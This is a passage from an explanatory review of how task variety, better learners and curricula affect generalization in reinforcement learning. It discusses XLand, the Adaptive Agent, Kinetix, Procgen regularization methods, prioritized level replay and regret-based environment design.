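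The experiment shows that pretraining in XLand helped a great deal, but not how much of that help came from varied goals. The general agent had already spent 200 billion steps learning to move, carry objects and interpret images in XLand, while the new agents had to learn all of this from scratch. A fairer comparison would use an agent trained for as many steps in as many XLand worlds, but with only one goal. The paper's main comparisons changed parts of the training method and kept the variety of goals the same.

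### Rules that the agent has to discover

In the original XLand, the agent knows its goal from the start and the physics never changes. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* also varied the rules and hid some of them. Even the most skilled agent cannot be expected to solve such a task on its first attempt, because it lacks necessary information. The study's Adaptive Agent (AdA) was meant to find that information by experimenting and use it on later attempts.

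The new version, XLand 2.0, adds production rules. When a rule's condition becomes true, the objects in the condition disappear and the objects listed in the rule replace them. For example, a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come close together. Goals are simpler than before, with only one predicate each, so most of the variety now comes from the rules rather than the goals.

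To generate a single-player task, the researchers picked a goal and a chain of one to four rules that the agent has to trigger to get the objects it needs. They also included up to ten irrelevant objects, along with dead-end rules that can use up something essential and make the task impossible. Finally, they hid some information about the rules, so the agent might know only that a rule exists, or might see a rule with an object or a relation missing.

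In few-shot adaptation, AdA gets several tries at each task, and each try lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. It remembers earlier tries using a Transformer, the type of network used in large language models, which can refer back to stored traces of earlier steps. In the main experiments, this memory covered 1,800 steps, enough for six tries of the maximum length. Unlike the 2021 agent, AdA also observes its reward, so it can tell what worked.

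A hand-made task called Wrong Pair Disappears shows how AdA uses its tries. The agent has to hold a black cube, but there are none in the world. One hidden rule creates a black cube from the right pair of objects, while another destroys objects that the agent needs. With only one or two tries, AdA tests different combinations and sometimes ruins its chances. With more, it repeats the combination that worked and collects the objects more efficiently. After eight tries, it scores nearly as well as a fine-tuned copy of the agent.

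The single-player AdA had 353 million parameters, or adjustable weights, and trained for 100 billion steps. On 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, it improved with extra tries on more than 80%. Training with several tries per task did not harm its zero-shot performance, which matched that of an agent trained with only one. AdA had at most six tries per task in training, yet it kept improving up to 13. Agents improved beyond that point only when the researchers trained them with up to 24 tries, and a longer memory helped further.

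They also trained a 533-million-parameter version on a mixture of single-player and two-player cooperative tasks. It improved with practice on almost 90% of its test tasks. Two copies of this agent did much better together than one copy with a partner that moved at random, even on tasks that a single player could complete. In some hand-made tasks, the copies worked separately at first, then settled on a division of labour after a few tries.

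### The comparison with human players

The claim that AdA adapts as fast as people comes from a test with 100 human players and 30 hand-made tasks. The players first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how the rules work. Because players would remember a task they had already done, each player did each task under only one limit, which was one, two, three, five or eight tries. This gave about 19 results for every combination of task and limit.

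Both AdA and the human players scored higher on their last try when they had more tries. In most tasks, AdA improved at least as steeply as the players, especially over the first few tries. AdA solved some tasks that the players could not, and the players solved some that AdA could not. Some players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the researchers also compared AdA's and the players' scores with their own best results. AdA still improved as fast as the players on this measure.

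The comparison covers only the time spent on the new task. AdA had already trained for the equivalent of more than a century of continuous play in XLand, while the human players had practised on 23 tasks there and had a lifetime of experience elsewhere. The result therefore shows that an agent can learn to adapt quickly within a family of tasks it has trained on extensively, but it does not show whether the agent would adapt as quickly to a different family.

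### Testing breadth directly

Unlike the 2021 study, the Adaptive Agent study also compared otherwise similar agents trained on a smaller and a larger collection of tasks. In this comparison, a game means a goal together with its production rules.

| | Smaller pool | Larger pool | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 4,000 | 50,000 | 12.5 times |
| Games | 50,000 | 500,000 | 10 times |
| Tasks (worlds × games) | 200 million | 25 billion | 125 times |

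Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, especially at the 20th percentile, so the extra breadth helped most with tasks that agents found hard. The larger of the two networks tested gained more. The researchers suggested that large networks are particularly prone to overfitting a small pool. Zhang and colleagues' maze results are consistent with this, since their agents stopped memorizing exceptions once there were too many to store, and a larger network can presumably store more.

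Even 200 million tasks could be too few. Each try takes at least 75 steps, so the 100 billion steps of the main AdA run allowed at most 1.3 billion tries, enough to cover only about 5% of the tasks in the larger pool. The number of separate worlds and games probably matters more than the number of ways to combine them, and the counts of worlds and games are much closer to the level counts in CoinRun and Procgen.

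The number of worlds and the number of games increased together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of new layouts from that of new goals and rules. The larger pool also had more tasks but no new types of rule or relation. The result therefore supports the value of breadth within XLand, but only partly supports the idea that goals and rules matter more than layouts.

Another experiment kept the number of tasks the same and changed their complexity. Tasks on flat ground, for example, are usually simpler than tasks on uneven terrain. The researchers trained networks of different sizes on either a simpler or a more complex set of tasks, then tested each network on new tasks about as complex as those it had trained on. They concluded that a simple task space can limit how much a larger network helps. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* therefore recommends environments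 with no upper limit on complexity, such as those with many interacting agents.

The main tests of network size used Transformers with between 6 million and 265 million parameters, not counting the rest of the agent. Scores rose steadily with size. The gains were greatest when agents had many tries and on the tasks where scores were lowest, so size helped with adaptation more than with first attempts. However, the largest network was not always the best choice for a given amount of computing, and it did badly unless it spent the first 4 billion steps learning partly from a smaller, already trained agent. So more varied tasks were most useful to agents that were large enough and had a good start.

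### Kinetix: one goal, many machines

XLand's code is not public, which has made it hard for others to build on these results. XLand-MiniGrid (2023) is a fast, open-source version, but it replaces the 3D physics with a simple grid. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) instead generates tens of millions of two-dimensional physics tasks with its own open-source simulator.

Every Kinetix task is made of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and the agent controls all the thrusters and any motors on the joints. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one, which gives a reward of 1, without touching a red one, which gives a reward of -1. The agent also gets a small reward for bringing the green and blue shapes closer together. Depending on how the parts fit together, the task may be to walk on two legs, grasp an object, land a spacecraft or play pinball.

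Kinetix complicates the distinction between more levels and more kinds of task. By CoinRun's definitions, it varies only the layout, since the goal and the laws of physics stay the same. But the agent has a different body in each task and may need a completely different skill to control it. If the generator can build enough different things, layouts can evidently provide much of the variety that XLand gets from goals and rules.

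Matthews and colleagues trained agents for 5 billion steps on random tasks in three sizes, using a filter to select useful ones, and tested them on 74 human-designed levels. The agent solved most of the small test levels zero-shot. It solved fewer of the medium levels, and its progress on large ones was slow and uneven. The researchers suspected that a greater share of large random levels are impossible, which leaves the agent less to learn from.

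To test whether the agent had learned to control unfamiliar bodies, the researchers placed a target out of reach at the top of the screen and checked whether the agent moved underneath it. The agent did so reliably with a car and a thruster-driven craft, and somewhat less reliably with a snake. It also tended to do so with 2,000 randomly assembled bodies of three shapes each, though the tendency was weaker. An agent that acted at random showed no such tendency.

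Fine-tuning gave clearer benefits. The researchers further trained an agent from medium-sized random levels on each of the large hand-designed ones. On average, it learned faster than agents trained from scratch. It also learned to complete difficult versions of two standard walking and hopping tasks, which it could not do zero-shot and agents trained from scratch did not do consistently. But pretraining slowed learning on one level with a thruster and large obstacles.

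The most striking case was Car-Ramp, a level where a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. Agents trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. A general agent that had never seen the level succeeded about 5% of the time, and a little fine-tuning made it reliable. Its occasional successes gave it something to learn from, as easy levels may have done for agents in CoinRun-Platforms. Matthews and colleagues stressed that pretraining made this kind of difference on only two of the 74 levels.

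They also trained one agent to control seven bodies, modelled on standard robot simulations, and compared it with seven specialists, each trained on one body. The single agent learned to control them all, and joint training improved learning on some tasks, including walking. But it generally needed more training steps than a specialist to reach a given level on any one task, even though all seven tasks shared a goal and physics.

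### One simulator and one set of controls

The main objection to these results is that all the new tasks took place in the same simulator as the old ones. Stooke and colleagues deliberately kept the controls, the observation format, and the way players moved and gadgets worked the same in every XLand task. Objects always had similar physical properties, and a limited set of tiles made up the landscape. This consistency let agents reuse what they learned, but it also means that an agent facing a new task had already learned to see, move and carry things in that simulator.

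The new goals were made of familiar parts as well. An agent that has learned what "near", "holding" and "seeing" mean can understand a goal it has never seen by combining them. The hidden rules in AdA's tasks also used a small set of relations, shapes and colours that the agent had encountered throughout training. To discover a rule, it had to work out which of these were involved, a much narrower problem than discovering how an unfamiliar world works.

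Matthews and colleagues made a related criticism when they compared Kinetix with XLand. They argued that all XLand tasks involve the same kind of player acting in a world, and that it is unclear how XLand could represent a walking robot or a game of pinball. They considered Kinetix more expressive, but admitted that this was a subjective judgement. Kinetix's variety is also limited, however, because its hand-designed test levels use the same parts, goal and physics as the random ones, and the training generator could in principle have produced any of them.

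Defenders of varied tasks can fairly say that the XLand agents did much more than the agents trained on CoinRun. They followed goals absent from their training, and AdA worked out rules it had not been given. A game with one fixed goal cannot test either kind of generalization. But the experiments measured both only inside the environments where the agents had trained. Matthews and colleagues suggested that, with enough scale, an agent trained in simulation might be fine-tuned for real-world tasks, but they left that test to future work.

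## The case for a better learner rather than more levels

The winner of the 2020 Procgen contest did better with 200 levels per game than a standard PPO agent did with an unlimited supply. Results like this suggest that the number of levels a game requires depends on the learner, meaning the network and its training method. If so, a better learner could partly substitute for more levels. This would matter most outside games, where nobody can generate a new environment for every episode.

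### Two networks on the same levels

Cobbe and colleagues ran their CoinRun experiment with two networks. The smaller, Nature-CNN, has three convolutional layers and comes from the 2015 DQN agent. The larger, IMPALA-CNN, is deeper and uses residual blocks. These are groups of layers that add their output to their input, which makes deep networks easier to train. The table shows the percentage of unseen levels the agent completed with each network.

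| Training levels | Nature-CNN | IMPALA-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 72.5 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| 8,000 | 84.0 | 97.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.0 | 98.3 |

IMPALA-CNN trained on 1,000 levels did about as well as Nature-CNN trained on 8,000. With 2,000 levels, it slightly beat Nature-CNN trained on an unlimited supply. But it had no advantage with 100 levels, where both networks completed about two thirds of the unseen levels.

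IMPALA-CNN's advantage comes partly from greater skill at the game rather than less overfitting. Trained on 1,000 levels, it completed 97.7% of them, 12.9 points more than its completion rate on unseen levels. Nature-CNN, trained on 8,000, completed 88.9% of them and had a gap of 4.9 points. The comparison at 500 levels separates generalization from skill more clearly, because both networks completed nearly all their training levels (99.2% and 97.9%) and IMPALA-CNN still did almost 10 points better on unseen ones.

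An even larger version, with more residual blocks and twice as many channels per layer, did better still, but increasing the size further brought smaller gains. In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of channels, which multiplies the number of weights by about 4 and 16. The wider networks generalized significantly better after training on 500 levels, while Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train. This fits poorly with the Adaptive Agent study's suggestion that large networks are particularly prone to overfitting a small pool of tasks.

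### Remedies from image recognition

Researchers who train networks to label images have long used regularization, a set of techniques that discourage memorization. It was rare in deep reinforcement learning, presumably because it has no visible benefit when an agent is tested on the levels it trained on. Cobbe and colleagues tried several forms of regularization on IMPALA-CNN, training on 500 CoinRun levels.

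L2 regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

Here L is the ordinary loss, θ_i are the network's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A large weight has to reduce L by more than the penalty it adds, which favours simple rules that work on many levels over exceptions for individual ones. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units in each training pass, so the network cannot depend on a few units that respond to a particular level. Both methods noticeably reduced the generalization gap, and L2 reduced it more. Dropout also slowed learning, so agents using it trained for 512 million steps instead of 256 million.

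Image augmentation changes what the agent sees without changing the game. In this experiment, it covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours, which made the exact appearance of a level a less reliable cue. Batch normalization rescales the values inside each layer using the average and spread of the current batch of training examples. The result for one example depends slightly on the others in its batch, and this noise makes exact memorization harder. Both techniques improved scores on unseen levels.

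Added randomness helped more than any of these. In one version, the game sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. In the other, the researchers increased PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading out its action probabilities. The two gave similar improvements. The benefit may depend on the game, since Zhang and colleagues had found that sticky actions did not reliably prevent memorization in mazes. Cobbe and colleagues expected a smaller benefit in games that already contain a lot of randomness.

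Combining augmentation, batch normalization and L2 worked only slightly better than using the best of them alone. The researchers suggested these techniques may address similar causes of overfitting. They had little success combining added randomness with the other remedies.

Farebrother and colleagues tested dropout and L2 together in a harder setting, where DQN trained on only the default version of each of four Atari games. Regularization raised its zero-shot scores on seven of nine other versions. The score rose from 15.8 to 20.6 in the Freeway mode with changing car speeds, and from 259 to 456 in Space Invaders with sliding shields, although separate training runs varied widely there. It fell from 43.4 to 31.0 in a Breakout mode with hidden bricks. On seven of the nine versions, an agent trained from scratch still outscored the regularized agent's zero-shot performance.

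Regularization helped more with fine-tuning. The table gives scores for the same Space Invaders mode.

| Starting point | Training in the new mode | Score |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 50 million frames | 754 |
| From scratch | 100 million frames | 980 |
| Pretrained without regularization | 50 million frames | 926 |
| Pretrained with regularization | 50 million frames | 1,034 |

After 50 million frames of fine-tuning, the agents pretrained with regularization beat those pretrained without it on all nine versions. On eight of the nine, they also beat agents trained from scratch for 50 million frames. Regularization therefore produced features that were easier to reuse, even when the agent's existing behaviour did not carry over.

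### Choosing the right image changes

Augmentation works only if it doesn't change what the agent should do. A flipped image of a cat still shows a cat, but flipping a game screen swaps left and right, so the correct action may change. The best augmentation also differs between games.

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, automated this choice. Their method, UCB-DrAC, selects from eight changes, including cropping, rotating and recolouring the image. It penalizes the network if its action probabilities or its estimate of future reward differ between the original image and the altered one. Before each update, it picks the change f with the highest value of

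$$Q_t(f) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(f)}}$$

Q_t(f) is the agent's average return after recent updates that used f, N_t(f) is the number of times the method has picked f, and t counts the updates. The second term is a bonus for changes that the method has rarely tried, and c sets its size. The average uses only recent returns because the agent keeps improving, which makes old results misleading.

UCB-DrAC automatically chooses how to alter the training images for each game. After training on 200 levels of each Procgen game, it scored 139.7 on unseen levels, on a scale where PPO scored 100. Using the best single alteration for each game scored about the same (138.1), while choosing one at random scored only 103.4. UCB-DrAC's score fell to 125.9 without its penalties for responding differently to the original and altered images, so how the agent used the altered images mattered as well as which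 alteration was chosen.

### Separating the policy from the value estimate

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, identified a cause of overfitting that does not arise in image recognition. PPO both chooses actions and estimates the value of each state, which is the return it expects from there on. It uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Agents that learn from images usually use one network for both jobs.

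But the value may depend on details that have nothing to do with the right action. In the Procgen game Ninja, the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal that is always to its right. Raileanu and Fergus compared two levels whose opening scenes are essentially the same except for the background, which is black in the first and blue in the second. The agent should move right in both, but it finishes the first in 24 steps and the second in 50, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the starting values are about 9.8 and 9.5. Nothing in the opening scene shows how long the level is, so the network can predict these values only by memorizing which background goes with which level. If the same network also chooses the actions, they may come to depend on the background too.

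PPO agents trained on more levels predicted values less accurately but generalized better, which fits this explanation. It is weak evidence by itself, since a larger set of levels is harder to memorize in any case. The more direct test was to separate the two jobs. Simply using two networks had failed in earlier work, because the policy network learned useful features largely from predicting values. Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained it to predict the advantage instead:

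$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here V(s) is the value of state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour, so it depends less on how much of the level remains. A second network predicts the value. In tests on four games, this method, DAAC, generalized better than a version that also had two networks but still trained the policy network to predict values.

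An extended version, IDAAC, trains another small network to predict which of two observations from an episode came first. It then trains the policy network to make this prediction impossible, which removes information about the remaining length of the level. The table compares the methods after 25 million steps on 200 levels of each Procgen game.

| Method | Main idea | Training levels | Unseen levels |
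|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Standard method | 100 | 100 |
| Rand-FM | Passes images through random filters | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| IBAC-SNI | Limits and adds noise to the network's information | 103.4 | 102.9 |
| Mixreg | Blends pairs of observations | 104.2 | 114.6 |
| UCB-DrAC | Chooses image changes automatically | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | Trains the policy and value in separate phases | 144.5 | 152.2 |
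| DAAC | Predicts the advantage in the policy network | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | Also hides the order of observations | 132.2 | 163.7 |

Each column is scaled separately to put PPO at 100, so the difference between the columns is not the generalization gap. Nearly all of IDAAC's gain came from separating the policy and value networks, since hiding the order of observations added only 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs. PPG was designed to speed up learning rather than improve generalization, yet it came close to DAAC on unseen levels. As with IMPALA-CNN, some of the apparent improvement in generalization may just be better learning.

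### Seeing more of each level

Once an agent has learned a good route, it sees little of the rest of the level. Weltevrede and colleagues tested whether this hurts generalization in their four-room maze. They trained DQN agents on the same 40 tasks for 500,000 steps, but varied how long the agents kept taking frequent random actions. Agents that explored for longer did about as well in training and better on unseen tasks, including tasks with room layouts they could never have reached in training.

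*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a cross-shaped grid with the goal at its centre. In each of four training tasks, the agent starts at the end of a different arm, and the background is a different colour. On the shortest routes, the colour always predicts the correct direction, so the agent can learn "move down when the background is this colour". If it wanders into the other arms first, it sees the same colour paired with every direction and has to use its position instead.

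Their method, Explore-Go, begins each episode with a random number of exploratory steps, then lets PPO learn from wherever the agent ends up. It clearly improved performance on new background colours in the cross-shaped grid. On Procgen with 200 levels, it seemed to help in three games, made no significant difference in 11 and may have slightly hurt in two. The researchers suspected their exploration method was not finding enough new situations. In all three games where it seemed to help, objects move by themselves, so the scene changes even if the agent hardly moves.

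The same mechanism may help explain why random actions worked so well in CoinRun. They push an agent off its usual route, so it has to learn what to do in more of the level.

### Planning in place of more tasks

The agents so far have all been model-free, which means they choose actions without predicting where those actions will lead. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) tested whether planning reduces the number of training tasks an agent needs. In each task, the agent had to cross a grid of 12 by 12 squares to reach a goal without stepping in lava. Each square in the training grids had a 40% chance of containing lava, although there was always a safe route. The test grids used probabilities from 25% to 55%.

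Zhao's agent, Skipper, generates 32 candidate intermediate positions and keeps 12 that are well spread out. It estimates how hard it is to travel between them, finds a good route, and heads for the first position on it. It chooses again when it arrives or after eight steps. On the way, it attends to only a few parts of the grid. This divides a long, unfamiliar problem into shorter ones that are more like those it has already solved.

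Zhao trained agents on 1, 5, 25, 50, 100 or an unlimited number of tasks, with 20 runs for each. With 50 tasks, Skipper did significantly better on unseen grids than a model-free agent with the same basic network. The model-free agent caught up only when it had a new task in every episode. But Skipper did badly with just one task, and it too improved as the number grew. Planning did not guarantee success. Director, an established planning agent, did well when it trained on a single task but deteriorated quickly as Zhao added more.

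### How much of the gap remains in Procgen

Researchers still use training on 200 levels as a standard test. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses this test, with the games at their easier setting. The 500-level test uses the harder setting, which needs about eight times as much computing, so published scores for it are less common.

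Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, reported one of the larger improvements on the 200-level test. They started with VSOP, an algorithm that uses dropout to represent its uncertainty about the best policy and uses that uncertainty to guide exploration. They gave its network the last 16 frames instead of one, replaced its image filters with ones that also detect patterns over time, and doubled the number of channels. The average score on unseen levels rose from 0.42 to 0.64, where 1 is roughly the best achievable score.

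The remaining shortfall of 0.36 is larger than the original improvement of 0.22. It includes any weakness on the training levels as well as the generalization gap. Jesson and Jiang used the same settings for all 16 games and thought tuning them for each game would raise the scores further.

They also gave PPO a network with the new filters and eight frames, but this did not produce the same benefit and worsened performance on some games. They tentatively suggested that PPO does not gather informative experience fast enough, so a more powerful network has more opportunity to memorize repetitive data. If this is right, a better network and better exploration can each increase the benefit of the other, unlike the remedies in CoinRun, whose benefits overlapped.

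Scores averaged across games can hide games in which nothing carries over to new levels. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared standard PPO agents with random play. In Heist, after 25 million steps on 200 levels, agents scored 6.94 on their training levels, where random play scored 3.54, and 3.00 on unseen levels, where random play scored 3.15. Training had produced no measurable benefit on new levels. Because PPO is a basic learner, this result doesn't show what the best methods can achieve.

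Keshari also found that the way agents choose actions during testing can reverse a result. In Miner, after 8 million steps, agents scored 5.93 on unseen levels when they sampled actions from their learned probabilities. When the same agents always took the most probable action, they scored 0.60, below the 1.17 from random play. Comparisons between learners are therefore unreliable unless all the learners choose actions by the same rule.

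### What a better learner cannot replace

None of these studies reports an agent trained on 200 or 500 levels that matches the same agent trained on unlimited levels, which supports the case for more levels. Even the winning team in the 2020 contest scored higher with unlimited levels. CoinRun's results from combining remedies also suggest that gains from separate studies should not be added together, because several techniques may be solving the same problem.

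Many of the remedies also make training more varied. Recolouring the screen gives an agent some of the variety it would get from levels with different colours, and Explore-Go shows it more situations within the levels it already has. Other methods depend on a designer knowing in advance what the agent should ignore. IDAAC, for example, assumes that the time remaining in a level is irrelevant, and Raileanu and Fergus acknowledged that this assumption will not help with every problem. With enough varied levels, an agent can learn from experience which details to ignore.

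## The case for choosing tasks well rather than adding more

In the standard CoinRun and Procgen experiments, every training level was equally likely to come up, no matter how good the agent had become. In a larger task space, this wastes much of the training, because an agent learns little from a task it always completes or one where it never earns a reward. Researchers who work on curricula therefore argue that the number of possible tasks matters less than which ones the agent trains on and when.

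### Raising the difficulty after a win

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) tested a very simple curriculum on four arcade-style games. They wrote level generators with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1, which affects things like the number of enemies and how hard the layout is to navigate. Training starts at difficulty 0. The setting rises by 0.01 when the agent wins and falls by 0.01 when it loses, so reaching the hardest levels takes at least 100 wins. For comparison, other agents trained only at difficulty 1. The table gives average scores on new levels of difficulty 1.

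| Game | Hardest levels throughout | Adaptive difficulty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Zelda | 4.38 | 4.51 | 6.87 |
| Solarfox | 32.43 | 21.40 | 51.83 |
| Boulderdash | 8.32 | 4.86 | 29.80 |

In Frogs, the player must cross roads and water to reach a goal. Agents that started on the hardest levels never learned to do this, while those trained with adaptive difficulty won 57% of the time. Adaptive difficulty made little difference in Zelda and lowered scores in the other two games, although the fixed-difficulty result for Solarfox comes from a single run.

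In Boulderdash, the agents scored well in training but stopped winning once the difficulty setting reached about 0.2. Wins and losses move the setting by the same amount, so it stops rising when the agent wins about half its episodes. The agents therefore trained only on easy levels and were unprepared for the test.

### XLand's three tests

XLand tasks vary in too many ways for a single difficulty setting. Stooke and colleagues instead tried out each candidate task on the agent itself, a method they called dynamic task generation. The current agent plays the candidate ten times, and so does a control policy that acts at random. The agent trains on the task only if it passes three tests, given here with the paper's example thresholds:

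1. The task is not too easy. The agent earns more than 450 of the 900 possible points in none of its ten episodes.
2. The task is not too hard. The agent beats the control policy by more than 2 points in all ten.
3. The task requires some skill. The control policy averages less than 5 points.

Suppose a task is to hold a black pyramid that lies at the top of a ramp. The control policy earns 4 points in one of ten episodes and nothing in the rest, an average of 0.4, so the task always passes the third test. Whether it passes the other tests depends on how good the agent has become.

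| Stage of training | Agent's scores in ten episodes | Test 1 | Test 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Nine zeros and a 35 | Pass | Fail | Rejected |
| Middle | Between 60 and 310 | Pass | Pass | Accepted |
| Late | Between 380 and 610 | Fail | Pass | Rejected |

These thresholds are so strict that a single failure in ten episodes is enough to exclude a task. The best thresholds may also change as the agent improves, so Stooke and colleagues used population-based training. They trained several agents in parallel, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperformed another, the system replaced the weaker one with a copy of the stronger and slightly altered the copy's thresholds.

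From the third generation of agents onwards, the accepted tasks had stronger opponents, more competitive goals and fewer alternative ways to earn a reward, although the researchers did not specify how tasks should get harder.

### Training without the filter

Stooke and colleagues measured the filter's contribution by removing it. In their first experiment, agents learned from scratch with both the filter and the special reward for meeting a goal and then undoing it. These agents earned some reward on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. Results got significantly worse as the researchers removed the two aids one after another, and agents with neither learned no meaningful behaviour.

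The second experiment used agents that, like those of the third generation, began by imitating an already trained agent. The researchers compared normalized scores at the 10th percentile after 20 billion steps. Replacing population-based training with a fixed range of settings lowered the score by about 20%. Replacing the goal-attention network as well, which estimates the value of each option in a goal separately, lowered it by about another 30%. Removing only the task filter from the full method lowered it by about 65%, more than the other two changes together.

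Agents trained without the filter still got tasks from the same enormous space, so a lack of variety cannot explain the drop. The drop on typical games may have been smaller, however, because the 10th percentile is sensitive to failures on hard games.

A third experiment tested whether training in generations helps. The researchers kept training the fourth generation for as long as the fifth, and the fifth still did better.

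### Prioritized level replay

XLand's filter needs 20 episodes to judge one candidate. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, found a cheaper measure in the episodes that the agent plays anyway. Their algorithm, PLR, keeps a score for each level the agent has played:

1. Before each episode, PLR chooses at random between a new level and a replay. In the experiments with a fixed training set, the probability of a replay was the share of levels already seen, so replays became more common over time.
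2. For a replay, it favours levels with high scores and levels that the agent has not played for a long time.
3. After the episode, it updates the level's score.

The score is the average size of the errors in the agent's value estimates:

$$S = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T} |\hat{A}_t|$$

Here Â_t is the estimated advantage at step t, or how much better or worse play turned out than the agent had predicted, and T is the episode length. An agent learns to predict the outcome accurately on levels it always fails or always solves, so those levels should get low scores. Levels where the outcome still varies should get high scores.

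The probability of replaying level i is then

$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\mathrm{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\mathrm{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

where rank_i is the level's position when PLR sorts levels by score, and c − C_i is the number of episodes since the agent last played it. In Procgen, β and ρ were both 0.1. The exponent 1/β is then 10, so the first term makes the top level 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely to come up as the second. One replay in ten depends instead on how long ago the agent played each level. This keeps the scores up to date as the agent changes, and the benefit of PLR disappeared when the researchers used only one of the two terms.

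After training on 200 levels of each Procgen game, agents trained with PLR scored 128 on unseen levels, on a scale where agents given levels at random scored 100. UCB-DrAC, which alters the training images, scored 130, and the two methods together scored 176. In Dodgeball, the average score was 1.7 with neither method, 1.8 with PLR, 5.1 with UCB-DrAC and 10.3 with both. So the two methods seem to address different problems, unlike the ones combined in CoinRun.

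The Adaptive Agent trained with a modified version of PLR that kept an archive of 1,000 tasks. With probability 0.2, the agent trained on a task from the archive. Otherwise, the system drew a new task and tested the agent on it without training. If the new task scored higher than the lowest-scoring task in the archive, it replaced that task. The score came only from the agent's last try at a task, because errors in earlier tries may just mean the agent is still experimenting.

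*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compares PLR with random sampling and with an updated version of the XLand filter in which the control policy does nothing. Both PLR and the filter did much better than random sampling, whether agents had one try or many. PLR did best, especially with many tries. Under both methods, agents trained mostly on simple tasks at first and on more complex ones as they improved. The researchers trained one agent per method because they had seen little variation between runs.

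### Searching for levels with high regret

Later work treats PLR's score as an estimate of regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own return:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = U(\pi^*_\theta, \theta) - U(\pi, \theta)$$

θ stands for the level's settings, U is the expected return, and π*_θ is the best policy for that level. If the best possible return is 10, an agent that averages 2 has a regret of 8, and an agent that has mastered the level and averages 9.8 has a regret of 0.2. An impossible level has a regret of zero because no policy can do better. Regret is a safer target than failure because a generator rewarded for making the agent fail can produce impossible levels.

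Regret is also attractive in theory. A generator and an agent can be set against each other, with the generator trying to maximize the agent's regret and the agent trying to minimize it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the two reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy, the agent can solve every solvable level. This result holds under certain conditions on the rewards, and it doesn't show how to reach the equilibrium in practice.

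Regret is hard to compute mainly because nobody knows the best policy for a newly generated level. PAIRED, which Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore trains a second agent, the antagonist, and estimates regret as the amount by which the antagonist outscores the first agent. This difference is the generator's reward, so the generator gets no reward for an impossible level, where both agents fail.

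PAIRED's generator is hard to train because it makes many decisions while building a level but receives only one reward at the end, which gives little information about which decisions mattered. Mead and colleagues add that such generators tend to produce levels with too little variety. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) contrasts PAIRED, which creates levels but adapts slowly, with PLR, which adapts quickly but can only choose among existing levels. The paper also extends PAIRED's theoretical guarantee to a version of PLR.

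ACCEL, introduced by Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues in 2022, combines replay with a simple form of evolution. It makes small random changes to levels with high estimated regret, such as altering a few blocks in a maze, and keeps the new versions whose estimated regret is also high. *TRACED* (2025) describes ACCEL's advantage over PLR as the ability to reuse the structure of a good level instead of waiting for the random generator to produce another.

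### Do the estimates measure regret?

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that the two most common estimates of regret are poor guides to which levels an agent can learn from. One, positive value loss, is like PLR's original score but counts only the steps where the agent did better than predicted. The other, maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts the agent's predicted value from the highest return it has achieved on the level.

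The researchers tested both estimates in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot uses distance readings to find its way around obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, so it did not pick out the levels the agent solved only sometimes. Positive value loss was a little better, but so noisy that many mastered levels scored as high as useful ones. A curriculum based on either estimate therefore spends much of its time on levels the agent can already solve.

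These curricula also had little advantage over random sampling. With one robot, all methods had similar average success rates on random levels, and with four, neither PLR nor ACCEL outperformed random sampling.

Regret itself worked better than the estimates of it. In the single-robot version, the researchers could check which levels were solvable, and agents that trained on the solvable levels they failed most often did very well. The same rule did badly without this check because it favoured impossible levels.

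Rutherford and colleagues proposed a simpler score called learnability:

$$\text{learnability} = p\,(1 - p)$$

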